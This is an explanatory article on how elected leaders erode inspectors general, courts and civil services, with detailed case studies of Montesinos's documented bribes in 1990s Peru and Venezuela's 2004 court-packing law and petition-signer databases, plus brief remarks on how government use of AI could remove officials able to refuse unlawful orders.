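# How executives weaken inspectors general, courts and civil services, and what AI changes

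## What oversight bodies do and what makes them independent

An oversight body is a public body whose job is to examine the actions of those in power, overrule them or refuse to take part in them. Most modern states have several, including auditors who check a ministry's accounts, judges who strike down decrees, and career officials who decline to sign what the law forbids. They check leaders between elections and examine conduct that voters would otherwise never hear about. Since the 1990s, elected leaders in several countries have weakened these bodies, mostly by steps that were legal or looked legal. Governments have now begun to hand official work to artificial intelligence (AI), which could make oversight bodies quicker to weaken or harder to restore.

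### Finding out, overruling, refusing

An inspector general is an official inside a US government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports to both its head and Congress. A 1978 law set up the first 12 under common rules, and there are now 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (updated August 2026). The idea grew out of a congressional investigation that found widespread mismanagement and weak internal audit units at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. A Senate committee later saw a conflict of interest in letting auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit.

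Most oversight work is unglamorous. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the inspector general audited waiting times across a whole region, inspected access to care at a single facility, and investigated employees for allegedly manipulating the waiting-time figures. An inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. If a problem is serious or flagrant, however, the agency head must send the inspector general's report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days.

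Courts can go further and cancel a leader's actions. The Venice Commission, in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), holds that independent and impartial judges should be able to review both laws and executive acts, and that governments must implement the rulings. (The commission advises the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, on constitutional law.) Many countries have a separate constitutional court to decide whether statutes comply with the constitution.

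Civil servants can check a leader because officials have to act on a decree before anyone is paid or arrested under it. Most countries with a professional civil service have some form of merit system, which ties hiring and job security to competence rather than political loyalty, so that an official who objects to an unlawful instruction does not automatically lose their job. The Venice Commission treats such a service as a possible further safeguard against the abuse of majority power, and wants laws that protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It is most explicit about outright refusal in the case of prosecutors, who it says should be in a position not to apply instructions that contradict the law.

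These bodies depend on one another. US inspectors general take complaints from agency employees and must protect their identities. An inspector general's investigation can lead to a prosecution, which goes before a judge. If employees stop complaining, the inspector general has fewer leads, and a case may never reach a judge.

### Six parts of independence

Independence can fail in quite specific ways, but US law has no standard definition of it for inspectors general, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Congress's audit office once called it largely a state of mind. Laws can't mandate a state of mind, so rule-makers work on the conditions around it. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), issued by INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, sets out eight principles for its members. These can be merged into six parts, which also fit courts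 and civil services reasonably well.

| Part | One example |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes | The president picks half of the 70 US inspectors general, with the Senate's consent; agency heads pick the other half. |
| Legal powers | An inspector general can subpoena documents, and the agency head can block an audit only in some national security cases. |
| Money and staff | Congress sees the budget an executive branch inspector general asked for alongside the figure the president proposes. |
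| Access to records | The inspector general for the US intelligence agencies must certify whether the office had full and direct access to information. |
| Publication | Most US inspectors general must post an audit online within three days of giving the agency head the final version. |
| Obedience | Public authorities have to comply when a court finds their acts unconstitutional. |

INTOSAI concedes that no audit office in the world meets all of its provisions, and no state institution can be absolutely independent. In a real case, it is therefore useful to ask which part of an institution's independence is weakening and what else depends on that part.

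Removal rightly gets the most attention. A separate Congressional Research Service report quotes the Supreme Court's remark that a subordinate must fear, and obey, whoever holds the power to remove. The usual remedy is for-cause protection, which allows removal only for reasons set by law, such as neglect or misconduct. The Postal Service's inspector general has this protection, but those in the big departments do not. A president can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. President Trump removed 18 of them early in 2025 without giving even the notice.

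An executive can also stop an oversight body from working without firing anyone, by withholding its money. In September 2025 officials at the White House budget office declined to release money that Congress had already appropriated for the council that coordinates the inspectors general. The council closed for more than a month, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its website, which carries most inspectors' reports, went offline, as did some individual inspectors' sites, including forms the public uses to report fraud. This stopped publication on those sites and cut off some incoming information until the budget office released funds in November. The episode was short and reversible, but it shows the effect of withholding money unusually clearly because the inspectors' legal powers did not change.

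The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) similarly argues that a broad mandate is of little use to a national audit office without the funds to carry it out, and that the office's published reports achieve little if nobody has to follow up on them.

Damage to courts tends to come from several small changes at once. The Venice Commission lists some common ones: failing to vote on nominees, lowering the retirement age, raising the quorum, and moving a class of cases to another court. It notes that any one of these may be acceptable alone, and that it is often the combination that undermines independence. If parliament raises a court's quorum and also leaves several seats empty, the court may be unable to sit, even though its legal powers are unchanged and its remaining judges are still paid.

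### Erosion without a coup

In a coup, soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally oust the sitting leader. In a self-coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Both are sudden and visible to everyone.

In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Bermeo (2016) named the slower alternative "executive aggrandizement", the step-by-step weakening of checks on power by an elected leader. The leader stays in office, and each change either goes to some kind of vote or comes by decree from a freely elected official. Bermeo considers this use of votes and decrees the defining feature, because it lets the leader present the change as the will of the voters. She counts five self-coups in the 1990s, and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. The law professors Huq and Ginsburg (2018) similarly found that,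 over a quarter of a century, the risk of sudden collapse had fallen while the risk of gradual decay had risen sharply.

In Ecuador the steps built on each other, and almost every one had a popular mandate. In 2007 President Rafael Correa asked voters to approve elections for an assembly that would write a new constitution, and 82 percent agreed. He then persuaded the assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over lawmaking. In 2008 the new constitution won 64 percent in a referendum. New rules followed on licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. Correa was popular, and Bermeo credits his social programmes with unprecedented falls in poverty and inequality. By 2013 his party held 73 percent of the seats, more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

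Autocratic legalism is the usual method: the use of lawful procedures to dismantle limits on power. The term comes from the political scientist Corrales (2015), in *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela*, who meant something a little wider by it, namely the use, abuse and non-use of law in the service of the executive. His examples are from Venezuela under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro:

- Use: the legislature passed five laws between 1999 and 2013 that let the president rule by decree.
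- Abuse: officials fined critical newspapers selectively, or denied them the foreign currency they needed to buy paper.
- Non-use: the electoral authority let the ruling party break campaign rules. Corrales counted more than 45 types of irregularity over sixteen elections.

He also explains why such laws are so hard to fight. They often combine a clause that strengthens the president with others that benefit citizens, who therefore support the whole package. Opponents also have little to challenge because the laws were passed through the proper constitutional channels.

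Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, emphasizes new laws more, including new constitutions. The leaders she studied kept the institutions they inherited but used them for other purposes. A visitor to their countries would find a constitutional court, an election commission and a few opposition newspapers, and no tanks in the streets. She does not think the process is always completed. In Ecuador, Correa eventually accepted that he could not extend his term and let an election go ahead, and as of 2018 she thought the country had avoided the worst, at least for the time being.

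An officer ordered to surround parliament knows that the order is part of a coup, but a clerk who receives a new form for judges' retirement dates, issued under a valid statute, probably does not realize that it helps the executive weaken the courts. Even a clerk who did realize this might have no legal ground for refusing to use the form.

### The case against independent officials

Leaders who attack oversight bodies usually have an argument, and part of it is often right. Inspectors general and judges are unelected. A government that won office on a promise may find officials quietly obstructing it, and some of those officials will be mistaken or bad at their jobs. For-cause protection can shield them. The Congressional Research Service records the objection that it might stop a president from removing an inspector general for poor performance. Critics also complain that inspectors focus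 too much on compliance and too little on results, in effect counting who attended a job training course instead of who found work. Inspectors' offices review one another's work, but they check whether it met professional standards, not whether it did any good.

Sometimes entrenched elites deserved to lose power. Before Recep Tayyip Erdoğan consolidated power in Turkey, his changes weakened military and civilian elites whose own democratic credentials were poor, and Bermeo notes that even critics saw "a democratizing edge" in the changes.

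The standards that protect officials' independence also place limits on it. Under the INTOSAI declaration, auditors examine how a government carries out its policy, but not the policy itself unless a law specifically requires it. The Venice Commission accepts political appointments at the top of the civil service. It wants judges to answer for corruption and misconduct, but not for how they interpret the law unless there is malice or something comparably serious, and it warns against letting judges alone control judicial careers. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General* explains that in the United States, the ethics office, the Office of Special Counsel or the Justice Department can oversee officials in inspectors general's offices. Hardly anyone thinks officials should answer to nobody, so the dispute is over whom they should answer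 to, and the case is weakest for the person whose conduct they are examining.

### Telling reform from erosion

Scheppele suggests becoming suspicious when an elected leader mounts a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check that leader. This advice helps more with judging a pattern of conduct over several years than with judging a single bill. Turkey, and a year later Hungary, added judges to their constitutional courts and let those courts hear many more cases. Because more cases require more judges, critics could not tell whether this was support for an overloaded court or court packing, which means adding seats to a court, or emptying existing ones, to change its majority.

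Comparison with other countries does not settle the question either. American legislatures can draw electoral districts to their own advantage, but the districts must be nearly equal in size. German districts may vary in size by up to 15 percent either way, but proportional seats correct the overall result. A government can use rules from these two respectable democracies to steal an election if it combines American boundary-drawing with German variation in district size and leaves out both the equal-size requirement and the proportional seats.

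For most individual measures, a simpler and better test is whether the people proposing the change would accept their opponents using it. A government that only wants to relieve a busy court should accept the opposition helping to choose the new judges, or the next parliament filling some of the seats. If the plan makes sense only when the current majority picks every judge at once, workload is probably not the reason for it.

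The test has two weaknesses. Leaders who do not expect to lose can say yes without risk, and some people sincerely want weaker checks on everybody. Supporters of unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power, can consistently say that presidents of either party should be free to dismiss such officials. Their proposal passes the test but still weakens oversight. The test therefore needs a second question: once the change is in force, can someone outside the leader's control still find out what the leader is doing, overrule it or refuse to carry it out? Both questions should cover the whole series of changes, since each change may look harmless on its own. Scheppele would add that leaders may alter basic constraints only with sustained supermajority support and respect for those who disagree, so one good election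 is not enough.

The test is the same whether the government is left-wing or right-wing, religious or secular. Scheppele also distinguishes promoting an ideology from using law to dismantle checks, although the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Autocratic Legalism 2.0*, which reports on a later comparative project, questions how clearly the two can be separated.

### People and information

All of these checks depend on a leader needing other people's cooperation and on information reaching those who can act on it. A leader who wants to misuse an agency needs its lawyers and payment clerks to go along, and any of them may refuse or tell others. Inspectors need records and tips. Courts need a litigant who knows that something happened, and then evidence. When the Venice Commission revised its checklist in 2025, it named the accountability of individual human decision-makers among the premises of the rule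 of law that new technology is affecting. If software does the official's work, there may be no one left to refuse an unlawful order, and people outside the government may have no way to learn of it.

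## Peru, 1990 to 2000: what it cost to buy judges, legislators and television

When Peruvians elected Alberto Fujimori president in 1990, inflation was above 7,000 percent and the state was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, in a war that eventually killed 69,000 people. Fujimori was a political novice without an established party. In April 1992 he closed Congress and purged the courts. Elections and a new constitution soon followed, but by the late 1990s his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, was secretly paying many of the people who ran the restored institutions. Montesinos kept receipts and filmed the handovers, so researchers can compare what he paid to control the courts, the legislature and television.

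### The closure of Congress and the purge of the courts

On 5 April 1992 troops with tanks occupied the Palace of Justice and soldiers kept legislators out of Congress, according to the *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (1993) by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which monitors human rights for the Organization of American States. Within days Fujimori removed 13 Supreme Court justices, all eight members of the constitutional tribunal and the comptroller general. A decree of 23 April removed another 130 judges and prosecutors and barred judges from challenging their dismissal through *amparo*, the usual Peruvian remedy when the state violates a constitutional right.

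Fujimori argued that the old political system could not fight terrorism, corruption and economic decline. The military and most of the public supported him, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1992*. His government had the Shining Path's leader in custody by the end of 1992 and inflation down to 10 percent by 1995, when he won re-election. The commission objected that the government had dismissed the judges first and considered their appeals afterwards, though it did not deny that the courts might need reform. It also noted that committees of the closed Congress had been helping to expose human rights violations. *The Dilemmas of Democratization in the Andes* suggests that Fujimori also had a less public motive: he knew he was in legal jeopardy and wanted impunity for himself and his military allies.

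The new judges had much less job security. The commission found in *Administration of Justice and Rule of Law* that by 2000 more than 80 percent of Peru's judges were "provisional", meaning that the authorities could remove them without cause. The Supreme Court had 16 posts, two of them vacant, until the body that ran the courts created 16 more. Provisional judges then held 18 of the 32 seats, and a law of December 1997 gave them full voting rights. The government defended temporary courts as a way to clear the backlog of cases, and the voting law as equal treatment for judges doing equal work. But the Supreme Court also chose a member of the National Elections Board, which would decide whether Fujimori could run for a third term.

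The Constitutional Court, which replaced the old tribunal in 1996, lasted less than a year at full strength. In January 1997 three of its seven judges ruled that a law allowing a third term could not apply to Fujimori, while the other four abstained. One of the three, Delia Revoredo, complained to Congress of intimidation and stolen documents. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found in a 2001 judgment that the committee Congress set up to investigate instead accused her and the two colleagues who had ruled with her. Congress dismissed all three in May 1997. The court needed six votes to strike down a law and had only four judges left, so it could no longer do so.

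### Payments with paperwork

Montesinos had left the army in disgrace, accused of selling secrets to the United States, and then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. As head of the intelligence service, he controlled a secret budget that Congress did not supervise. By 2000 he could spend about $1.1 million a month from it as he liked, and other agencies added about $750,000 in unrecorded cash.

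McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used his records to work out what he paid judges, politicians and media owners between 1998 and 2000. They had transcripts of 66 meetings and some of the signed receipts, which they got from a Peruvian journalist. They also drew on congressional inquiries, books by insiders, and interviews with former officials and the two chief prosecutors. Some of the evidence comes from people with reasons to lie, so McMillan and Zoido looked for more than one source where they could.

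The paperwork was formal. A legislator who changed sides signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party, and a promise on congressional letterhead. One member promised to "directly receive instructions". Channel 2's owners signed a contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast, required his written approval for any political programme, and set a penalty of 1 percent a day if he paid late. In the Congreso de la República's *Transcripción del vídeo N.° 1678*, a shareholder in Channel 5 goes to a desk with Montesinos and signs a document while another shareholder watches.

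No court would have enforced these deals. Montesinos usually paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke an agreement lost future income, and because of the tapes, nobody could expose him without exposing themselves. According to McMillan and Zoido, the tapes also protected him from Fujimori, who could not safely fire him while he had them. With more than 1,600 people to keep track of, he probably also needed the records for ordinary bookkeeping.

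### The prices

All the amounts below are in US dollars, the currency Montesinos generally used.

| | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 (all judges) |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Television channels paid monthly | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million |

Judges received payments two or three times their official salaries. One legislator held out for three weeks and got $50,000 a month. Newspapers cost less than television. The owner of one tabloid received about $60,000 a month, at $3,000 to $4,000 per front-page headline. Many people also took favours. One judge on the elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an American education for his daughter, and Montesinos added a first-class air ticket.

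McMillan and Zoido estimate that a typical channel cost about a hundred times as much as a politician, and that judges were slightly cheaper than politicians. The ratio varied by channel. At $500,000 a month, Channel 2 cost as much as 50 to 100 senior judges, or 25 to 100 legislators. Channel 4, which had the largest audience, received $1.5 million a month, as much as 150 to 300 judges or 75 to 300 legislators. Channel 5's price is less clear, because the paper puts it close to Channel 2's but also lists a $9 million contract, which would come to $1.5 million a month if it ran for six months, as Channel 4's did.

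These ratios compare a whole company with one person, and bribing a single judge could not give the government control of the courts. It is fairer to compare totals. Television cost at least ten times as much as a majority in Congress and about twelve times as much as the judges. The judges' total is partly a guess, because there are no figures for 26 of the judges named as bribe-takers. Even if the true total were twice as high, television would still have cost about six times as much as the judges.

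### Why television cost so much

McMillan and Zoido infer from these prices that television was the strongest check on the government. They give two reasons why Montesinos would pay so much for it.

Television owners could demand more partly because Montesinos needed nearly all of the channels but only some of the politicians and judges. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch, so that no single defector could threaten the majority, and five more to stay in their parties as informants. He did not need to bribe the other 52. On a five-member Supreme Court panel, he needed only three votes. But a single popular channel could do great damage by itself, so every owner could hold out for more money, however many others had already accepted bribes.

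The other reason is that television could inform the whole public at once. Citizens can force out a government that breaks the rules, but only if many of them act together, and it is risky to protest without knowing whether anyone else will. Someone who sees a crime reported on national television knows that the neighbours probably know about it too, while a reader of a small newspaper can't be sure. Economists call something common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too.

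On this view, a free press also protects the other checks. An honest judge who wanted to expose a corrupt colleague needed a news outlet to report it, and the tabloids Montesinos controlled could smear the judge first. Opposition candidates needed coverage too. Montesinos said of one candidate's press conference, "No television channel aired the press conference. It never existed."

McMillan and Zoido argue that controlling the media was valuable to Montesinos even without the courts, and that controlling both was more valuable. They argue that controlling the courts without the media was worth nothing to him.

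The last part looks too strong, because Montesinos used the courts to get control of a television channel. *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe* reports Channel 2 owner Baruch Ivcher's account that emissaries offered him $19 million for control of his investigative news programme. He refused. In 1997 the Interior Ministry stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship, and the law did not allow foreigners to own a channel. A compliant judge then gave control to minority shareholders who supported the government. The takeover set off protests in Lima and a case at the Inter-American Court, and Fujimori responded by withdrawing Peru from the court's jurisdiction. The government could silence an owner by force, but the backlash was large enough to give the remaining owners some leverage.

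### Other explanations for the price

Television owners were probably richer than judges, which must explain part of the gap in bribes. A few thousand dollars a month could double or triple a judge's income but would hardly interest the owner of a television company. However, the channels were heavily in debt, which is reportedly why their owners were willing to take bribes, and McMillan and Zoido think more solvent owners might have demanded even more.

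The effect of bargaining power on the bribes is harder to separate from the strength of each institution. Television owners could hold out for more only because a hostile channel was dangerous, so their high price is some evidence of television's strength. The low price of a legislator is much weaker evidence about the strength of Congress, because Montesinos needed only ten of the 69 opposition members and could bribe whoever was cheapest.

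Timing also affected the price. Channel 4 received $619,000 in October 1998, but its contract for $1.5 million a month ran from November 1999 to April 2000, the months before the presidential election. Bribing judges was cheap partly because the government could already dismiss most of them. Much of the effort to control the courts came in 1992, when the government used soldiers and drew international condemnation, neither of which is recorded in the bribe receipts.

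The prices are good evidence that television was the most expensive check left to buy in the late 1990s, but weaker evidence that it was the strongest, because they reflect what Montesinos believed, and he could be wrong. He had broadcasts transcribed around the clock and each politician's airtime measured, which AI could now do with hardly any staff. Yet he paid nothing to Canal N, a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. The family that owned it also owned *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper founded in 1839, and may have valued its reputation too highly to sell. Montesinos thought the newspaper too small to matter ("What do I care about El Comercio?") and may have thought the same of the channel.

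### The tape

By 2000 the government was in trouble. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 percent since 1998. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001), *El Comercio* reported in February that members of the ruling coalition had forged more than a million signatures to register Fujimori as a candidate. His main opponent, Alejandro Toledo, boycotted the second round of the election, alleging fraud. Calderón Bentin's *The Politics of Illusion* describes mass demonstrations in Lima that brought together unions, students and human rights activists. Fujimori still began his third term in July.

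On 14 September two opposition congressmen released a tape of Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, a member of Toledo's party, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Montesinos and his lawyers later complained that someone had paid a public official $100,000 to obtain it, which was less than a week of his payments to Channel 2. One of the two congressmen rejected the complaint in the Congreso de la República's *Es paradójico que Montesinos se manifieste sobre obtención de vídeos* (2004).

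Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Canal N showed the tape over and over. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Kouri first said the meeting was about drug trafficking and national security, according to the Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Secret video thrusts Peru spy chief into political scandal*. He later called the money a personal loan from the head of the secret police. The other channels soon broadcast the tape too, perhaps because so many people had already seen or heard about it.

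Two days after the first broadcast, Fujimori promised to dismantle the intelligence service and hold new elections in which he would not stand. Montesinos fled to Panama. In November the opposition won control of Congress, and Fujimori sent his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo. *The Permanent Coup* (2019) describes the prime minister, Federico Salas, announcing it at a press conference with "glum colleagues at his side". Salas later confessed to taking $30,000 a month from Montesinos. Congress refused the resignation and instead declared Fujimori morally unfit for office.

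Santander Joo and Domínguez Avila (2019) argue in *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government* that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules, as well as the broadcast, contributed to the change of government. McMillan and Zoido conclude from Ukraine that exposure is not always enough. In 2000, an opposition politician there released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in power. He controlled television and the newspapers, and the transcripts spread through the internet, so the case also fits their view that it matters who controls television. The Ukrainian recordings were also only audio, whereas Peruvians saw video of a congressman taking the cash.

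Peru reversed some of the damage quickly. Congress reinstated the three constitutional judges on 17 November, before Fujimori resigned. Ivcher recovered his station in December, and in January 2001 Congress restored the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction over Peru. The prosecutions took longer, and some 1,600 people eventually faced criminal charges. In February 2001 the Los Angeles Times' *After Fraud, Bribes, Videotapes, Peru Finds Hope in Disclosure* reported that Montesinos had left behind at least 2,400 videos. Critics were already accusing the interim government of releasing them selectively to hurt its rivals, and the mayor of Arequipa, who had himself met Montesinos, wanted all the videos made public before the April election.

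## Venezuela, 2003 to 2004: an enlarged supreme court and a database of petition signers

Montesinos had to pay the people he controlled one at a time. Hugo Chávez, a former army officer whom Venezuelans elected president in 1998, used cheaper methods. In May 2004 his supporters in the legislature passed a law that let them take over the country's highest court by simple majority. That year, government managers also began checking which of their staff had signed a petition for a recall vote against him.

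### A divided court

Only 0.8 percent of Venezuelans had confidence in the courts Chávez inherited, according to a 1998 United Nations survey cited in *The Courts*, part of Human Rights Watch's study of his presidency. In 1999 the assembly that wrote a new constitution declared a judicial emergency, and its commission removed hundreds of judges. The constitution then created a Supreme Tribunal of Justice with 20 seats. Justices had a single 12-year term, and the legislature needed a two-thirds vote to impeach one.

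The new court soon split. After military officers ousted Chávez for two days in April 2002, a narrow majority of justices found too little evidence to investigate four generals accused of taking part. In March 2004 the court's electoral chamber ordered that a referendum on recalling him go ahead. A week later the constitutional chamber, where his allies had a majority, overruled it. By then, lawyers thought the 20 justices were evenly divided between his supporters and opponents.

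### The law of May 2004

The law added 12 justices, two in each of the court's six chambers. If a nominee failed three times to win two thirds of the legislature, a simple majority was enough on the fourth vote.

The law also gave the legislature two ways around the two-thirds rule for removing justices. A simple majority could "nullify" a justice's appointment if the justice had given false information when nominated, or had harmed the court's prestige or functioning. And if the attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller unanimously accused a justice of a serious offence, the justice was automatically suspended until the legislature voted. The law set a ten-day deadline for calling that vote, but nobody could enforce it. Human Rights Watch, in *Separation of Powers Under Assault*, adds that the governing coalition passed the law by a simple majority, although the constitution appeared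 to require two thirds.

Supporters said the court was overworked and opposition justices were bending the law to help their side. Human Rights Watch accepted that some of the opposition had subverted the rule of law during the coup, and that some judges might have let politics sway them. The court's president, the attorney general and a pro-Chávez legislator assured Human Rights Watch that those with power over judges would use it with restraint.

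The workload argument for adding justices applied to only two of the six chambers. Even the court's president, whom lawyers considered a Chávez ally, said that extra justices in the other four would help only with administrative tasks. The electoral chamber had the fewest cases but still got two more justices. A heavy workload also does not justify making judges easier to dismiss. Iris Varela, a legislator in the governing coalition, said openly that the law would get "the 10 coup-backing justices" off the court.

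Mariner's *Court packing in Venezuela* compared the law with President Franklin Roosevelt's failed attempt to enlarge the US Supreme Court in 1937. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri (2023) argue in *Court-packing and democratic decay* that packing a court does not necessarily weaken democracy. Their counterexample is Argentina, where President Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five justices to nine to win support for his market reforms. But they list Venezuela among the countries where court packing played a major part in democratic erosion.

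The removals came before the new appointments. In June 2004 the legislature nullified the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who had written the ruling on the generals. It had tried in 2002, but the court stopped it with an injunction. This time the constitutional chamber let the removal stand. In July two justices behind the referendum ruling retired rather than face indefinite suspension.

*Venezuelan Leader Braces for Recall Vote* (Forero, 2004) reported fears that a packed court would settle a close referendum in Chávez's favour. He won the August vote with 59 percent, and the legislature did not fill the new seats until December. Pedro Carreño, a pro-government legislator, said of the appointments, "This time we will not score own goals." The legislature appointed 17 justices and 32 substitutes in one day.

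The enlarged court also controlled the careers of lower judges. Luis Velázquez Alvaray, one of the law's main sponsors, took a new seat and led the commission that removed 400 judges. As in Peru, most judges were provisional or temporary, so they were easy to dismiss. The share of judges with tenure rose from 20 percent in 2004 to 54 percent by the end of 2007, but the packed court oversaw those appointments too. Lawyers who challenged the 2004 law waited three years for the court to dismiss their petitions on procedural grounds. The court had refused to exclude from the case three justices whose own seats depended on the law, including Velázquez Alvaray.

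### How often the court ruled against the government

Four Venezuelan lawyers later analysed 45,474 decisions that three of the court's chambers issued between 2005 and 2013. Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014) summed up their findings by saying the court had "never ruled against the government". Un Estado de Derecho's *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015), which the Venezuelan lawyers' association submitted to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, gives the figures, which are less absolute than that summary.

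| Type of case | Decisions | Won fully or partly by the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Suits to annul administrative acts | 1,197 | 118 (10%) |
| Damages claims against public bodies | 363 | 89 (25%) |
| Disputes over public elections | 50 | 12 (24%) |
| Private parties' requests for urgent orders against public bodies | 966 | 17 (2%) |
| Public bodies' requests for urgent orders against private parties | 100 | 99 (99%) |

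People could therefore win, but mostly in small cases. Successful claims often concerned employment or fines, and no damages award exceeded $200,000. The constitutional chamber struck down many state and municipal rules and upheld two challenges to presidential decrees, one on ports and one on the state's legal office. It never found that the president had violated anyone's constitutional rights. The association found no ruling that obstructed a major government policy such as expropriation or currency controls. Nine of the twelve successful election cases were between the government's side and the opposition, and the government's side won eight of those nine.

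The association criticized the court, and its totals don't measure how strong each claim was. Courts elsewhere may also reject most suits against the state. The figures start in 2005, so they can't show how much changed after the law. The gap in urgent orders is the hardest to explain without assuming bias, although public bodies may have asked for them only when they had a strong case.

Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) tried to supply the missing comparison, using experts' ratings of courts from 1960 to 2021. They combined other Ibero-American countries into a weighted average whose ratings had tracked Venezuela's before 1999, then measured how far Venezuela's ratings fell below it afterwards. They conclude that the 1999 overhaul did the most damage and that the 2004 law entrenched it. *Courts between Democracy and Hybrid Authoritarianism* (2011) puts more weight on 2004, because the constitutional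 chamber had briefly been influential early in Chávez's rule. The mass removal of lower judges fits the 1999 date. But the highest court still ruled against the government's wishes in 2002 and in March 2004, so its capture was not complete before the 2004 law.

### From petition to public list

The 1999 constitution gave voters the right to recall an elected official halfway through the term. If 20 percent of registered voters signed a petition, the authorities had to hold a referendum. The opposition organised three petitions against Chávez. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) describes them in detail. The first, in November 2002, sought only a non-binding vote, and the Supreme Tribunal blocked it. The electoral authority rejected the second because people had signed before the midpoint of his term. The authority supervised the third itself, and nearly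 3.5 million people signed over four days from 28 November 2003. More than 4.7 million of the 12.4 million registered voters signed at least one petition.

Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, posted the names of the first petition's signers on his website and later added those from the other petitions. He said he wanted to let people check whether anyone had forged their signatures. In January 2004 Chávez authorised him to get copies of the third petition's forms, saying he wanted to expose false signatures. Human Rights Watch, in *Political Discrimination*, did not object to publication itself, because a recall petition is a public record and openness can help reveal fraud.

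But the government had also threatened the signers. In October 2003 Chávez said on television that history would record their names, identity card numbers and fingerprints. A billboard in Caracas read, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." In March 2004 the health minister said that doctors who had signed would lose their jobs, though he retracted this the next day. Still, when the electoral authority questioned 1.2 million signatures, more than half of those signers returned in May to confirm them.

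The names also went into Maisanta, a program covering every registered voter. A user who typed in someone's identity card number could see whether that person had signed the third petition, along with their name, birth date, address and participation in some government social programmes. According to Human Rights Watch, it also showed who had abstained in earlier elections and who had signed petitions against opposition legislators. Hsieh and colleagues date the program to spring 2004, but Human Rights Watch links it to the 2005 congressional campaign. Its designers said they wanted to democratise access to information. Tascón's list came off the web after the August referendum, but by then or soon afterwards copies of Maisanta were circulating widely in the public sector.

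### How managers used the lists

In March 2004 the National Council of Frontiers, a government agency with 22 employees, dismissed the four who were on the list of petition signers. One kept his job after insisting that someone had misused his identity card and promising to withdraw his name. Another, the lawyer Rocío San Miguel, told Human Rights Watch that her supervisor had accused her of disloyalty for signing.

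The lists also affected people who were not on the government payroll. A social fund stopped buying school uniforms from a cooperative after checking its members' "signature status". At a small-loans agency, María Isabel Graciani was ordered to screen out applicants on the list, and she refused.

At FOGADE, the state's deposit insurance agency, employees and a senior human resources official graded more than 500 colleagues on a scale from 1 (a committed Chávez supporter) to 6 ("radical political opposition"). They noted beside each name whether the person had signed the petition. The agency then dismissed more than 80 people. Former employees said the list had ranked all of them as opponents. Shortly before the dismissals, the agency's president had issued a decree reclassifying every employee as a political appointee, which left them without for-cause protection. A court later held that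 they were civil servants and ordered the agency to reinstate several of them.

Such victories were rare, because most dismissal letters gave no reason and the victims could not prove what the reason was. In April 2005 Chávez told employers to "bury" the list, and prosecutors opened an investigation, but Human Rights Watch knew of no convictions. In 2018 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held the state responsible for political discrimination against women officials on the list (*Venezuela es responsable por la desviación de poder y la discriminación política*, 2018).

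For at least 30 years before Chávez, Venezuela's two main parties had divided public jobs between their supporters, but the database let an official check almost any adult's record in a few seconds. A manager who wanted to please superiors could act alone, without a minister's order to dismiss a named person. The people affected had signed a petition that the constitution explicitly allowed, and they could not undo this once the database was in circulation. Private employers also reportedly used the lists against Chávez's supporters.

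### What signing cost

To measure how common retaliation was, which individual cases cannot show, Hsieh and colleagues matched Maisanta to the national household survey by birth date, sex and parish. Maisanta did not record sex, so they inferred it from voters' first names. The match gave them the signing records of 145,937 people surveyed from 1997 to 2006.

Signers had earned about 9.5 percent more than non-signers before the petitions, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers measured how the gap changed:

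Effect = (signers after − signers before) − (non-signers after − non-signers before)

The overall gap in pay and employment between signers and non-signers barely changed until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to non-signers'. Their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points according to the 2009 paper, and by 1.3 according to the version that Hsieh and colleagues published in 2011. Signers also became less likely to work in the public sector and more likely to work informally, usually for less pay and with less security.

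The clearest evidence that Maisanta mattered comes from comparing the petitions. People who signed the third petition, the only one in the program, lost about 9 percent of their earnings. Those who signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss, although Tascón's website had listed their names too.

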